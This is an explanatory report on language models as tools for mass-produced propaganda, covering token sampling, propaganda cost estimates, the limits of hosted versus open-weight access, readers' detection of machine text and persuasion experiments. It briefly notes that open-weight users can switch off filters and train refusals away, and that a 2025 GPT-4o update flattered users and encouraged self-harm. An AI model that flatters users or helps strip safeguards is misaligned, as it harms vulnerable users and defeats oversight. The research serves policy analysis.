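# Mass-produced persuasive text from open language models, and what restricting access can do

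## How a short prompt becomes an article, a letter or a story, and who can run the model

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which piece of text comes next. It can continue a letter from its first line or write a whole one on request. Most people use language models for ordinary work, such as drafting emails or writing computer code. The models also suit state propaganda offices, firms that run fake social media accounts for clients, and fraudsters, who need persuasive writing in bulk and do not want readers to know where it came from. Many capable models are free to download, and anyone who has downloaded one can run it without the developer's knowledge.

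### One token at a time

Language models process and generate text in tokens, chunks that average about three quarters of an English word. Given a prompt, the text a user supplies, the model computes a probability for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary being the next one. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training. In training, the model predicts the next token of a real passage, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token the author actually wrote more probable. Over billions or trillions of examples, the weights come to encode grammar, style and many facts, because all of these help predict the next token.

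Suppose the prompt is the start of a harmless letter, "Dear readers, from Monday the library will". In this invented example, the model gives "open" a probability of 50%, "be" 25%, "close" 15% and "remain" 6%, and spreads the last 4% evenly over 40,000 other tokens. The program then draws one token at random in those proportions. If it draws "open", it adds that word to the prompt, and the model computes new probabilities for what follows "will open". The next two draws might give "at" and "nine". This repeats until the program draws a marker for the end of the text. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so if the first draw had been "close", the announcement might have turned into an apology.

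As Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) write it in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it:

P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

If "open" has a probability of 50%, "at" has 60% after "open", and "nine" has 30% after "at", then "open at nine" has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3, or 9%. In ten runs of the same prompt, about nine of the letters will differ from this wording by the third word.

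The program draws tokens at random because always seeking the most probable text works badly for long, open-ended writing. When Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, search for the most probable continuation of a news story, it printed the name of one Mexican university over and over. Each repetition of a phrase raised the probability of the next. Drawing from the full list of tokens fails in the opposite way, because odd tokens, though individually very unlikely, are so numerous that together they come up often. If 4% of draws produced an odd token, a 200-token letter would contain about eight, and each would become part of the text that the model continues.

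Users therefore adjust how the program draws each token. Temperature, written t, controls how strongly the probabilities favour the likeliest tokens. The model gives each token a raw score u, and the program converts it into a probability by dividing exp(u/t) by the sum of exp(u/t) over all tokens. Setting t to 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, a lower value shifts probability towards the likeliest tokens, and a higher value spreads it more evenly. Top-k sampling keeps only the k likeliest tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales them in the same way. The settings affect the library letter as follows.

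| Next token | As predicted | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | 50% | 74% | 67% | 56% |
| be | 25% | 18% | 33% | 28% |
| close | 15% | 7% | 0 | 17% |
| remain | 6% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 40,000 others | 4% | almost 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, a temperature of 1.5 with no cut-off would raise the combined probability of the 40,000 unlikely words from 4% to about 73%, and the letter would become nonsense. The two cut-offs handle context differently. Hundreds of names are plausible after "a talk by the novelist", but there is hardly more than one candidate after "nine o'". A fixed k is too small for the first case and too large for the second, whereas the nucleus includes more or fewer words depending on their probabilities. Temperature is still among the most common settings, according to the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026), and people usually find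 a good value by trial and error. Lower values tend to give better but less varied text.

Investigators have often uncovered propaganda campaigns because many accounts posted the same copied text, as Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) point out in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*. A model that samples its tokens phrases the message differently on each run, with no extra effort from the user, which helps a campaign avoid this kind of detection.

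### From continuing a passage to following a request

GPT-2, which OpenAI at first withheld over fears of misuse, could only continue text it was given, so anyone who wanted a news article had to write the beginning of one. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 8 million web pages. Its best-known sample started from two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, which the model continued in the style of a science report. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), about half the attempts on familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonable, but results on technical subjects could be poor, and some samples described fires burning under water.

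Controlling the output more closely required fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. OpenAI gave the example of a model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, which let a user specify the star rating and product category of the review it would write.

Developers now do much of this work before release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first and largest round of training produces a "base model", which continues text, as GPT-2 does. Developers then fine-tune it on chosen examples and reward the outputs that people prefer. The model still draws one token at a time, but once it has seen enough requests followed by good answers, the most likely continuation of a request is an answer that meets it. A user can ask in one line for a polite 300-word letter to the local paper from a pensioner who objects to shorter library hours.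 Changing "pensioner" to "student" and "objects to" to "supports" produces the opposite letter in seconds.

After the change, users needed much less skill. In 2019 they had to write an opening that imitated the genre and throw away half the results. In January 2023 Goldstein and colleagues still listed a limit of about 1,500 words and a tendency to lose coherence in long passages. Current models write much longer and more coherent texts. Fine-tuning remains important because it is cheap, and anyone who has the weights of a finished model can modify it for a tiny fraction of what it cost to develop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, cites researchers who spent under $600 on fine-tuning to reach roughly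 the level of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time.

### Who holds the weights

Developers can share a model in many degrees, from keeping it entirely in-house to publishing the weights together with the training data and code. For misuse the important line runs between hosted and open-weight models. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and users reach it through a website, an app or an interface for programmers. An open-weight model is a set of files that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare what each arrangement allows, and the main differences come to this:

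| | Hosted model | Open-weight model on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | The provider can log and scan them | The developer sees neither |
| Refusals | The provider trains the model to refuse and adds filters around it | The user can switch off the filters and train the refusals away |
| Abusive users | The provider can close the account | There is no account to close |
| Later repairs | The provider updates the model for everyone | Users choose whether to take the new version |
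| Withdrawal | The provider can shut the model down | Existing copies go on working |

The last row was tested in practice in April 2025, when OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the old one. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model whose downloads Casper and colleagues put at more than 3 million a month. Websites that distribute the model can take it down, which stops casual users, but nobody can recall copies people have already downloaded.

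The table is a simplification, because many people use open-weight models through a company that runs them as a service. That company can log and filter text and ban users, even though the developer cannot. But a provider that sees every prompt may still not recognise abuse. A letter against shorter library hours reads the same whether a pensioner or a propaganda office requested it, so the provider has to look for clues in volume and in patterns across accounts.

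Open weights are also better than hosted models for some uses. A hospital can run a model without sending patients' records to another company, speakers of a minority language can adapt one for themselves, and independent researchers can study its internal workings. Anyone arguing for restriction has to weigh the loss of these uses.

### What the writing used to cost

People who worried about GPT-2 worried mainly that it would make persuasive text cheaper. A persuasion campaign that relies on fresh text has to pay writers, and Musser estimated how much of that cost a model could remove. Using press reports and job advertisements for Russian operations, he assumed wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour, which gives an average of about 44 cents a post. Generating a 40-token post with a model cost between 0.05 and about 2.5 cents at 2023 prices.

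Full automation is therefore far cheaper, but most campaigns would want a person to check the drafts. With w for the hourly wage, L for posts written per hour, α for how many times faster a person can review a draft than write one, IC for the cost of running the model per draft, and p for the share of drafts that are usable, the machine saves money whenever

(w/αL + IC) / p < w/L

A writer who earns $6 an hour and produces 15 posts an hour costs 40 cents per post. If reviewing a draft is six times as fast as writing one, each review costs about 7 cents, and generating the draft with a model adds a cent. If three drafts in four are usable, each finished post costs about 10 cents. Across 10,000 random combinations of plausible values, Musser found that using a model saves money once about 25% of its drafts are usable. A very reliable model cuts the cost of writing by up to 70%. With three usable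 drafts in four, a campaign of 10 million posts would save about $3 million, with a range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

The wide range shows how uncertain the estimate is. The wages come from a handful of reports about one country, and the reviewing speeds come from studies of programmers. The break-even point is more reliable because it hardly depends on wages or the price of running the model. It depends on whether checking is much quicker than writing, which seems very likely for short posts.

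### Four links between a text and a harm

Even when text is cheap to produce, a persuasion campaign does harm only if the text reaches readers, they find it believable, and it changes what some of them think or do. The accounts and pages that carry it also have to escape detection and removal for long enough to have that effect.

The number of people a campaign persuades is its audience multiplied by the share who find the message believable and the share of those who change their minds. If 100,000 people see a set of posts, 60% find them believable and 2% of those change their minds, the campaign has persuaded 1,200 people. Writing ten times as many posts persuades ten times as many people only if the audience grows to match, and models do not supply an audience. Musser notes that maintaining a network of fake accounts may cost more than filling it with text. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025),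 in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, likewise separate receiving a message from accepting it. After including the expense of getting voters to engage, they estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. That saving is much smaller than the fall in the cost of writing, and ordinary campaigning is still far easier to scale up.

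How much each step matters also depends on the aim. A campaign meant only to fill discussion of a subject with irrelevant posts does not need to persuade anyone, and a fraudster who sends a million letters can profit if a few dozen people believe them. Finding that a model's text is not very persuasive therefore gives little reassurance about spam or fraud.

### Whether one developer's restriction matters

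A developer has little control over audiences or fake accounts, but it decides who gets its model. How much that decision matters depends on what else is available. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, conceded that motivated actors could reproduce GPT-2 whether or not OpenAI released it. Training a model comparable to GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and now costs about $73, according to a calculation by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026).

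Musser estimated how much a provider can raise a propagandist's costs by monitoring its hosted model. If the provider monitors as well as it usefully can, and the propagandist's only alternative is to hire writers, monitoring adds between just under $1 million and $3.5 million to the cost of 10 million posts. If an open-weight model that is 90% as reliable exists, the added cost falls below $250,000 because the propagandist switches to it. The effect of monitoring therefore depends on how much better the restricted model is than the best free one at the particular task. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, and a short social media post can be written without the best model of either kind.

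However, propagandists do not always take the cheapest route. Musser describes networks of Twitter accounts that posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message, apparently because their operators had pasted its output without reading it. Operators this careless may well give up when they lose access to the convenient tool. Judging each release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what existing models, tools and human writers already allow, can also understate the total risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, can pass that test one by one and still raise the total risk a great deal.

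## Whether readers can tell machine-written text from human writing

Mass-produced text persuades only people who find it believable, and a campaign that hides its origin also depends on readers not noticing that a machine wrote the text. Researchers study this with credibility tests, in which people say how believable they find a text, and authorship tests, in which people guess whether a person or a machine wrote it. Since 2020, most readers have done little better than chance on authorship tests. A few, mostly people who use language models heavily in their own writing, get almost every answer right.

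### Believing a text and identifying its author

A reader may trust a weather report while knowing that a program wrote it, or reject a rant while feeling sure that a person wrote it. Researchers therefore cannot infer from a high credibility score that readers misidentified the author, or from a wrong guess about the author that readers believed the text.

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, had participants rate each news fragment on two sliders, one from "certainly machine" to "certainly human" and the other from "certainly fake" to "certainly legitimate". In most earlier studies, participants judged only whether a text was real or fake, and that scale has no right answer for a machine's accurate paraphrase of a true story.

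Asking people whether a machine wrote a text also prompts them to consider the possibility. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), participants compared passages of moral reasoning without knowing that a machine had written half of them. When asked who wrote the passages, only seven participants (2.5%) suggested a machine, and most of the others guessed undergraduates. People who come across a letter or a post online usually aren't prompted to think about machine authorship either. Authorship tests therefore probably overstate how often readers would notice machine text in ordinary life, although more people may suspect it now than in 2024.

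Readers' beliefs about who wrote a text can change how they rate it. In the University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing* (2026), people judged identical creative writing less authentic and less enjoyable when they thought AI had helped with it. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports a similar, moderate effect, with readers choosing a machine's literary exercises more often when a false label credited them to a human author. The effect does not always appear. In *Know Your Author* (2026), short stories scored 4.72 on average with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Still, anyone measuring the quality of machine text has to hide the author's identity from the people rating it.

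### What chance level means

When half the texts in a test come from a machine, tossing a coin gets 50% of the answers right on average. So does answering "human" every time. It helps to look separately at the share of machine texts a reader catches and at the false positive rate, which is the share of human-written texts that the reader wrongly calls machine-written. In a balanced test,

accuracy = (share of machine texts caught + 1 − false positive rate) / 2

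Someone who flags 90% of the machine-written texts but also flags 90% of the human-written ones scores (0.9 + 1 − 0.9) / 2, or 50%, which is no better than guessing.

An accuracy of 50% is the wrong benchmark when a test contains unequal numbers of human and machine texts. About 98% of the fragments in the study by Loth and colleagues were machine-written, so a participant who always answered "machine" would have been right about 98% of the time. Loth and colleagues compared average slider positions instead.

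*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2025) reports that participants took the texts of 9 of the 13 models for human writing at least half the time, and concludes that most of the models write indistinguishably from people. This threshold can mislead because readers in such tests often answer "human" more than "machine". If they accept two thirds of the genuine texts as human but only half of a model's, they can partly tell the two apart. Judging whether they can therefore requires comparing how often they accept each kind of text as human.

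### The Cornell tests of GPT-2

Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell University, and Miles McCain used early access from OpenAI to test whether readers found GPT-2's text credible. In the first test, GPT-2 continued a New York Times story 20 times, and participants saw only the best three or four results. Solaiman and colleagues reported in 2019 that about 66% of readers found the 355-million-parameter version's text credible, compared with about 75% for the 774-million and 1.5-billion-parameter versions, which was close to the figure for the real article.

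Picking the best outputs greatly inflates measures of how convincing a model's text is. Suppose one continuation in five is convincing. A batch of 20 will contain about four good ones, and readers who see only those four will think the model nearly flawless. The chance that four continuations drawn at random would all be convincing is 0.2⁴, or less than 1 in 600. Selection also hides differences between models. A model that writes 4 good continuations in 20 and a model that writes 12 look the same when readers see only the best four from each.

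The first Cornell test measured GPT-2 together with an editor who picked the best drafts, which is reasonably realistic because a propagandist can do the same. But the editor's time costs money, and Musser estimates that a model saves money only if at least about 25% of its drafts are usable. GPT-2 would have missed that threshold if only 4 drafts in 20 had been good enough. The test is therefore good evidence that a patient operator could get a believable article out of GPT-2, but weak evidence that anyone could mass-produce such articles.

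The follow-up removed the human choice by generating the texts automatically. Readers gave the three versions average credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, from smallest to largest. Roughly doubling the parameters from 774 million to 1.5 billion had added 0.19 points, which OpenAI called marginal. The methodological *Appendix* (2020) to the journal article describes prompts of only one or two sentences, so the model had to invent most of each story.

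*Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, a Brookings article by Kreps and McCain, reports that people could point to grammatical and factual errors in a story and still conclude it was authentic, explaining the errors away. Human reporters also make errors, so an error suggests a machine only to someone who already suspects one. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, the journal article by Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), concluded that people were "largely incapable of distinguishing" the model's text from human writing. It also found that readers' party loyalties affected which stories they found credible.

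### News articles after GPT-2

OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it, reports a test in which about 80 participants for each model size judged whether news articles were written by a person or a machine. Participants were right 52% of the time for the largest version, a figure also given in the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023). Accuracy varied widely between articles. Only 12% of readers correctly identified a report about a church splitting over gay marriage as machine-written. Only 61% correctly identified the easiest article, about the actor Joaquin Phoenix and a tuxedo, even though one speaker in it repeated "You can change your mind" three times in a row.

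Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, ran a larger test on three kinds of writing. They recruited 780 people online, gave each of them five passages of a little over 100 words, and asked whether a person or a machine had written each one. Accuracy fell between one model and the next:

| Kind of text | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 62% | 48% |
| Local news | 57% | 51% |
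| Recipes | 55% | 50% |
| All | 57.9% | 49.9% |

With about 1,950 judgements per model, luck could move the overall result by roughly two percentage points either way. Readers therefore had some ability to tell GPT-2's text from human writing, but showed none with GPT-3's. Those who read GPT-3's stories caught 36% of them but also called about 40% of the human stories machine-written. About half of all answers included the word "definitely", whichever model people were judging.

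The reasons people gave help explain the failure. They mentioned spelling, grammar and style about twice as often as content, although models already wrote fluently and made most of their mistakes in facts and logic. Some took a spelling error as proof of a human author and others as proof of a machine. Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of short training on 1,170 new participants. Neither written instructions nor comparing matched pairs of texts helped significantly. Three practice rounds with the answers explained raised accuracy to 55%, with the biggest gain on stories (8.6 points) and hardly any on news (1.9 points).

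In later tests using news, readers have mostly performed near chance. Readers of the Columbia Journalism Review averaged 59.87% in a quiz on the opening sentences of five news stories, some of them written by ChatGPT. They had chosen to take a quiz on the subject, which may have raised their scores. Loth and colleagues collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people and found almost no difference between the average slider positions for human and machine text. But if people saw human and machine fragments in proportion to the number of each, fewer than 50 of the judgements concerned human writing, which weakens the comparison.

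The comparison between models rests on far more data, and it matters more for open-weight models. Readers' average ratings for the six models ranged from 0.44 to 0.55, on a scale where 0.5 means undecided. Readers were no better at recognising text from small open-weight models with 7 billion parameters than text from GPT-4o, a much larger hosted model. So losing access to the best models may make no difference that readers would notice in a propagandist's short news pieces.

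### Letters and other personal writing

The closest evidence on letters comes from texts in which people present themselves to strangers. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises six experiments in which 4,600 participants were 50 to 52% accurate at telling machine-written from human text in job applications, dating profiles and the profiles of people letting their homes. The systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reports similar difficulty among professionals familiar with the genre. Spine surgeons could not tell which personal statements in applications for training posts came from a machine, though only eight took part. In another study, 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not distinguish a model's replies to readers' questions in a newspaper's mental-health column from those of human experts.

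Answers to open questions in online surveys gave a different result. In *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* (2024), participants identified the author correctly 76% of the time, but did worse as the answers got longer, whereas other research has found longer texts easier to identify. One possible explanation is that people write short, careless survey answers, which make a model's tidy sentences look odd. People usually take more trouble when writing to a newspaper or a member of parliament, so political letters are probably more like the personal statements than the survey answers. No experiment described here tested such letters, and someone who receives forty on the same subject has more clues than someone who receives only one.

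### Poetry and fiction

Readers have scored below chance at telling machine-written poems from human ones. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, asked ChatGPT for poems in the style of ten poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary American Dorothea Lasky, and used the first five it produced for each. Each of 1,634 participants then read five real poems by one poet and five imitations. They were right 46.6% of the time. Random guessing would average 50%, and bad luck cannot explain a score that low over 16,340 guesses, so these readers must have shared a mistaken idea about how machines write.

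Readers seem to make this mistake because they expect a machine's poem to be bad, so when they like a poem, they conclude that a person wrote it. The imitations were simpler and easier to follow, and 89% of them rhymed throughout, compared with 40% of the real poems. In a second experiment, 696 people scored the imitations about one point higher for overall quality on a seven-point scale. Porter and Machery found that participants who were told a machine had written a poem scored it 0.8 points lower than participants who believed a human had written it.

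The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the experiments in a reply titled *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). He may be right about the poems' quality, but the guessing result could still hold, because the experiment measured what its participants noticed, and about 90% of them read poetry a few times a year at most. Selection also matters. In an earlier study that Porter and Machery cite, readers could spot machine poems drawn at random but not those a person had picked as the best of a batch. By the time of ChatGPT, readers failed to spot machine poems even without that selection.

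For fiction, a test with trained and untrained readers comes from Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They asked graduates of leading American creative-writing programmes, and the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to write up to 450 words in the style of a particular prize-winning author. Then 28 trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared a human and a machine excerpt without knowing which was which. In one version of the test the models worked from instructions and examples alone. In another, the researchers had fine-tuned ChatGPT on the author's complete works. The readers chose the machine's excerpt as the better written in these shares of comparisons:

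| Readers | Instructions and examples only | Fine-tuned on the author's works |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | about 27% | 58% |
| General readers | about 57% | 70% |

The figures in the middle column are converted from the published odds ratios, 0.13 and 1.82. General readers slightly preferred the machine-written excerpts even before fine-tuning, but hardly agreed with one another about which excerpts were good. The trained writers agreed much more, and before fine-tuning they clearly preferred the human excerpts. Fine-tuning removed much of the cliché that had counted against the machine-written excerpts. The trained writers then mostly chose those excerpts, and agreed even more closely on quality. Fine-tuning and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author.

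These readers chose the better excerpt but did not guess who wrote it, so the results do not measure how accurately readers can identify machine text. They do suggest why trained readers might recognise ordinary machine fiction but not fiction from a model fine-tuned on one good writer. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) finds the same divide across earlier studies, with average readers often preferring machine stories and expert judges preferring human ones. In a blind quiz run by the New York Times in March 2026, readers split almost evenly between passages from well-known novels and machine alternatives, according to figures in the blog post *Problems with AI prose*. For science writing, 65% preferred the machine's version to a passage by Carl Sagan.

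A full-length story may contain more signs of machine authorship than a 450-word excerpt. *StoryScope* (2026) describes software that could distinguish stories of about 5,000 words by five models from human ones using only their narrative choices, even after editing had changed the style. The models' stories resembled one another more than the human stories did. Nobody has shown that ordinary readers notice these differences.

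### Readers who can tell

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, got a very different result with news and magazine articles. They paired 150 articles of under 1,000 words from American publications, such as the Associated Press and Scientific American, with 150 that models wrote under the same titles and subtitles. Four readers who never used language models for writing performed like the participants in earlier studies. They identified 57% of the machine-written articles, mislabeled about 52% of the human ones as machine-written, and rated their confidence at 4 out of 5.

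Five other readers often used language models for editing, copywriting or similar work. On the first 60 articles, they caught 93% of the machine-written texts and mislabeled about 4% of the human-written ones. They had received no training or feedback on their answers. Over all 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong once. The vote stayed accurate when the researchers had a model paraphrase the articles and when they told another model to write in a more human way.

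Voting accounts for part of this. If five readers are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 99% of the time. If each is right 50% of the time, so is the majority, which means a panel of ordinary readers gains nothing from voting. Individually, the five experienced readers scored between 79% and 96% over the whole experiment. One of them caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, then OpenAI's most advanced model, after relying too much on informality as a sign of a human author. Another mistook 30% of the human-written articles for machine-written ones in the set that included articles by Claude, a model this reader had never used.

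When explaining their judgments, untrained readers treated any unusual word or a neutral tone as a sign of a machine. They also expected people to make fewer grammatical errors than models, when people make more. Experienced readers knew which words models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and looked for vague, optimistic endings and predictable structure. They also noticed that reporters keep writing "says" where models tend to write "notes" or "explains". Someone who edits a model's drafts every day sees hundreds of labelled examples, far more than the three that Clark and colleagues could offer.

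### How both results can be true

Most studies recruit people without regard to experience and average their guesses, which hides the few skilled readers. Russell and colleagues deliberately looked for skilled readers. They tested five people, found one who was nearly perfect, and recruited four more with a similar background. They selected readers much as the Cornell team selected the best continuations. Both designs show what is possible at the top end, but not how common it is. The four recruits make it unlikely that the first reader was just lucky, but a group of five is too small to show what share of frequent users could do the same.

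The texts also differed in length, and an article of several hundred words gives readers more evidence of a model's habits than a passage of 100. Russell and colleagues also used fairly plain prompts to generate their articles, and a model's usual style is easiest to detect for someone who knows it. Their readers saw no text from a model fine-tuned on a single author, which is the case where Chakrabarty and colleagues' trained writers changed their minds. Russell and colleagues' readers also knew that half the articles were machine-written, whereas readers of a newspaper's letters page don't know how many of the letters are.

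People can learn at least some of the skill. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked which the person wrote. Participants who were told after each of 17 pairs whether they were right became significantly more accurate and better at judging how sure to be. Those who were told nothing until the end made the most mistakes when they felt most confident. Immediate feedback had produced no improvement in the self-presentation experiments. Part of the difference may be that choosing between two texts side by side is easier than judging one alone. It is also less like real life.

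The signs readers learn to look for may go out of date when models change. The experienced readers were tested on text from models released in 2024. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found in November 2026 that the leading language models could recognise machine text about as well as specialised software, so current models still leave traces. It is not known whether people who learned the patterns in GPT-4o's writing can see the traces in newer models' text.

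For a campaign aimed at the general public, the untrained majority of readers matters most, and they offer almost no protection against short machine-written texts. Skilled readers are more useful as editors or investigators, who can examine a suspicious article and explain their suspicion to others, but they are too expensive to read everything. Russell and colleagues paid about $2 per reader for each article, so a verdict from a panel of five costs around $10, while Musser put the cost of generating a short post at no more than a few cents. Even careful readers wrongly accuse some people. Given 1,000 letters, 50 of them machine-written, a reader who catches 93% of machine texts and wrongly flags 4% of human ones would find about 46 of the machine-written letters and accuse 38 people who had written their own.

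## Whether reading the text changes minds

In large experiments, a short political message written by a language model moves readers about 6 to 10 points towards its position on a 0 to 100 scale, measured a few minutes after reading. Messages written by people are about as persuasive. Conversations with a model move people further, but few people outside paid studies discuss policy with a chatbot that disagrees with them.

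Readers' failure to recognise machine text seems to add little to its persuasive effect. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), AI-written messages raised support for various policies by an average of 9.74 points. Some participants saw a label naming an AI as the author, some saw one naming a human, and the rest saw none. About 95% of the people with the AI label believed it, but their opinions moved only about one point less than those of people with the human label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The labels did not identify who was behind the messages, though, and a covert campaign has more reason to hide its sponsor than its use of AI.

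### How the experiments measure persuasion

Nearly all the evidence comes from randomised survey experiments. Researchers randomly assign people to read a message or to join a control group that does not read it, then ask everyone how far they agree with a statement. Because the assignment is random, the two groups are alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so if their answers differ by more than luck would produce, the message caused the difference.

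Suppose 1,000 people rate the statement "The library should keep its present opening hours" from 0 to 100, and half of them first read a letter in favour. If the control group averages 50 and the readers average 56, the letter raised the average rating by six points. That average could mean that every reader moved six points, or that one in ten moved sixty and the rest did not move.

Some researchers instead compare the share of people in each group who agree at all. They also report the difference in percentage points, but it can be much larger, because a small shift in opinion moves many people into agreement if they started just short of it. Results on the two measures are therefore not directly comparable.

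People's answers to such questions vary widely, so detecting small effects requires large samples. If the standard deviation, a measure of this spread, is 30 points, chance alone will make the averages of two groups of 500 differ by up to 3.7 points in 95% of experiments. The library experiment could therefore detect a six-point effect but would usually miss a two-point effect.

### Real propaganda against GPT-3

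Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, compared articles generated by GPT-3 with articles from real covert campaigns. They took six English-language articles of 151 to 308 words that journalists or researchers had traced to Russia or Iran, and summed up the main claim of each in a sentence. The claims included that most American drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians and that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border. Several of the claims were false or debatable. For each topic, the researchers gave GPT-3 a sentence or two of the original article and three examples of propaganda on other subjects, and used it to generate three articles. They discarded outputs only if they were too long or too short.

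In December 2021, 8,221 American adults rated four of the six claims without having read anything about them. They then read an article on each of the other two topics and rated those claims as well. These are the shares who agreed or strongly agreed:

| What people had read | Agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, all 18 | 43.5% |
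| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles from an edited prompt | 46.4% |
| Edited prompt, best of three articles on each topic | 52.7% |

GPT-3's articles raised agreement by 19.1 points, and the original articles raised it by 23. Two of GPT-3's 18 articles did not make the intended claim, and after a person removed them, the remaining difference could have been due to chance. The other 16 were usable, a rate of 89%, which is far above Musser's break-even point of about 25%.

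Editing the prompt had a similar effect. The original propaganda contained spelling and grammar mistakes, so the researchers corrected the examples and gave GPT-3 a plain statement of the claim. Without any human checking, the resulting articles were about as persuasive as the originals.

The 52.7% figure needs more caution, because the researchers used the survey results to pick the best article on each topic. A propagandist would have to run a similar survey to choose equally well. Some of the selected articles will also have come first by luck. If readers were spread evenly, each article had about 390, and the best of three equally good articles would score about two points above its true level. Even allowing for this, the selected articles would score higher than the originals.

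These are large effects for a few hundred words, and the choice of claims probably explains part of their size. Most people have no settled view on whether Saudi Arabia offered to pay for a wall, so an article about it may be all the information they have. By contrast, opinions on abortion or immigration rest on years of experience and argument. The researchers rightly told everyone at the end that the articles were propaganda, so they could not measure how long the beliefs would have lasted.

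Goldstein and colleagues expected newer models to do at least as well as GPT-3, since larger models were already outperforming it on related tasks.

### How much a larger model adds

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied how a model's size affects its persuasiveness in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. They tested 24 models on 25,982 American adults. Twenty-two were open-weight models with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters, which the researchers fine-tuned on the same 10,000 general examples so that differences in later training would not obscure the effect of size. The other two were GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, then among the best hosted models. Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten policy questions, such as whether to abolish the electoral college, for a total of 720 messages.

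A model of average size in the sample moved readers 5.77 points. Larger models did better, and the researchers fitted this relation to the results:

effect of model B − effect of model A = 1.26 × ln(parameters of B / parameters of A)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so multiplying a model's size by a given factor always adds the same number of points. Doubling the size adds 1.26 × 0.69, or about 0.9 points. A tenfold increase adds 1.26 × 2.30, or about 2.9 points. The developers of the two hosted models had not published the models' sizes, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each. For the 43-fold increase from 7 billion to 300 billion, the formula predicts a gain of 1.26 × 3.76, or about 4.7 points.

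Each additional point therefore requires more parameters than the last. Doubling a 7-billion-parameter model takes 7 billion more parameters, while the same gain from a 300-billion-parameter model takes 300 billion more. The formula may also overestimate the gains for the largest models. A curve that levels off fitted the data somewhat better, and it predicts less than one extra point for a 3-trillion-parameter model, compared with the formula's 2.9. This comparison was exploratory, and another curve that fitted only slightly worse implied a gain of up to five points.

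### Why a small model could match the largest

When the researchers compared individual models, Qwen1.5-7B, a free Chinese model with 7 billion parameters, was not significantly less persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo or Claude 3 Opus. This doesn't necessarily contradict a predicted gap of 4.7 points, because a comparison of two models is much less precise than a line fitted to 24.

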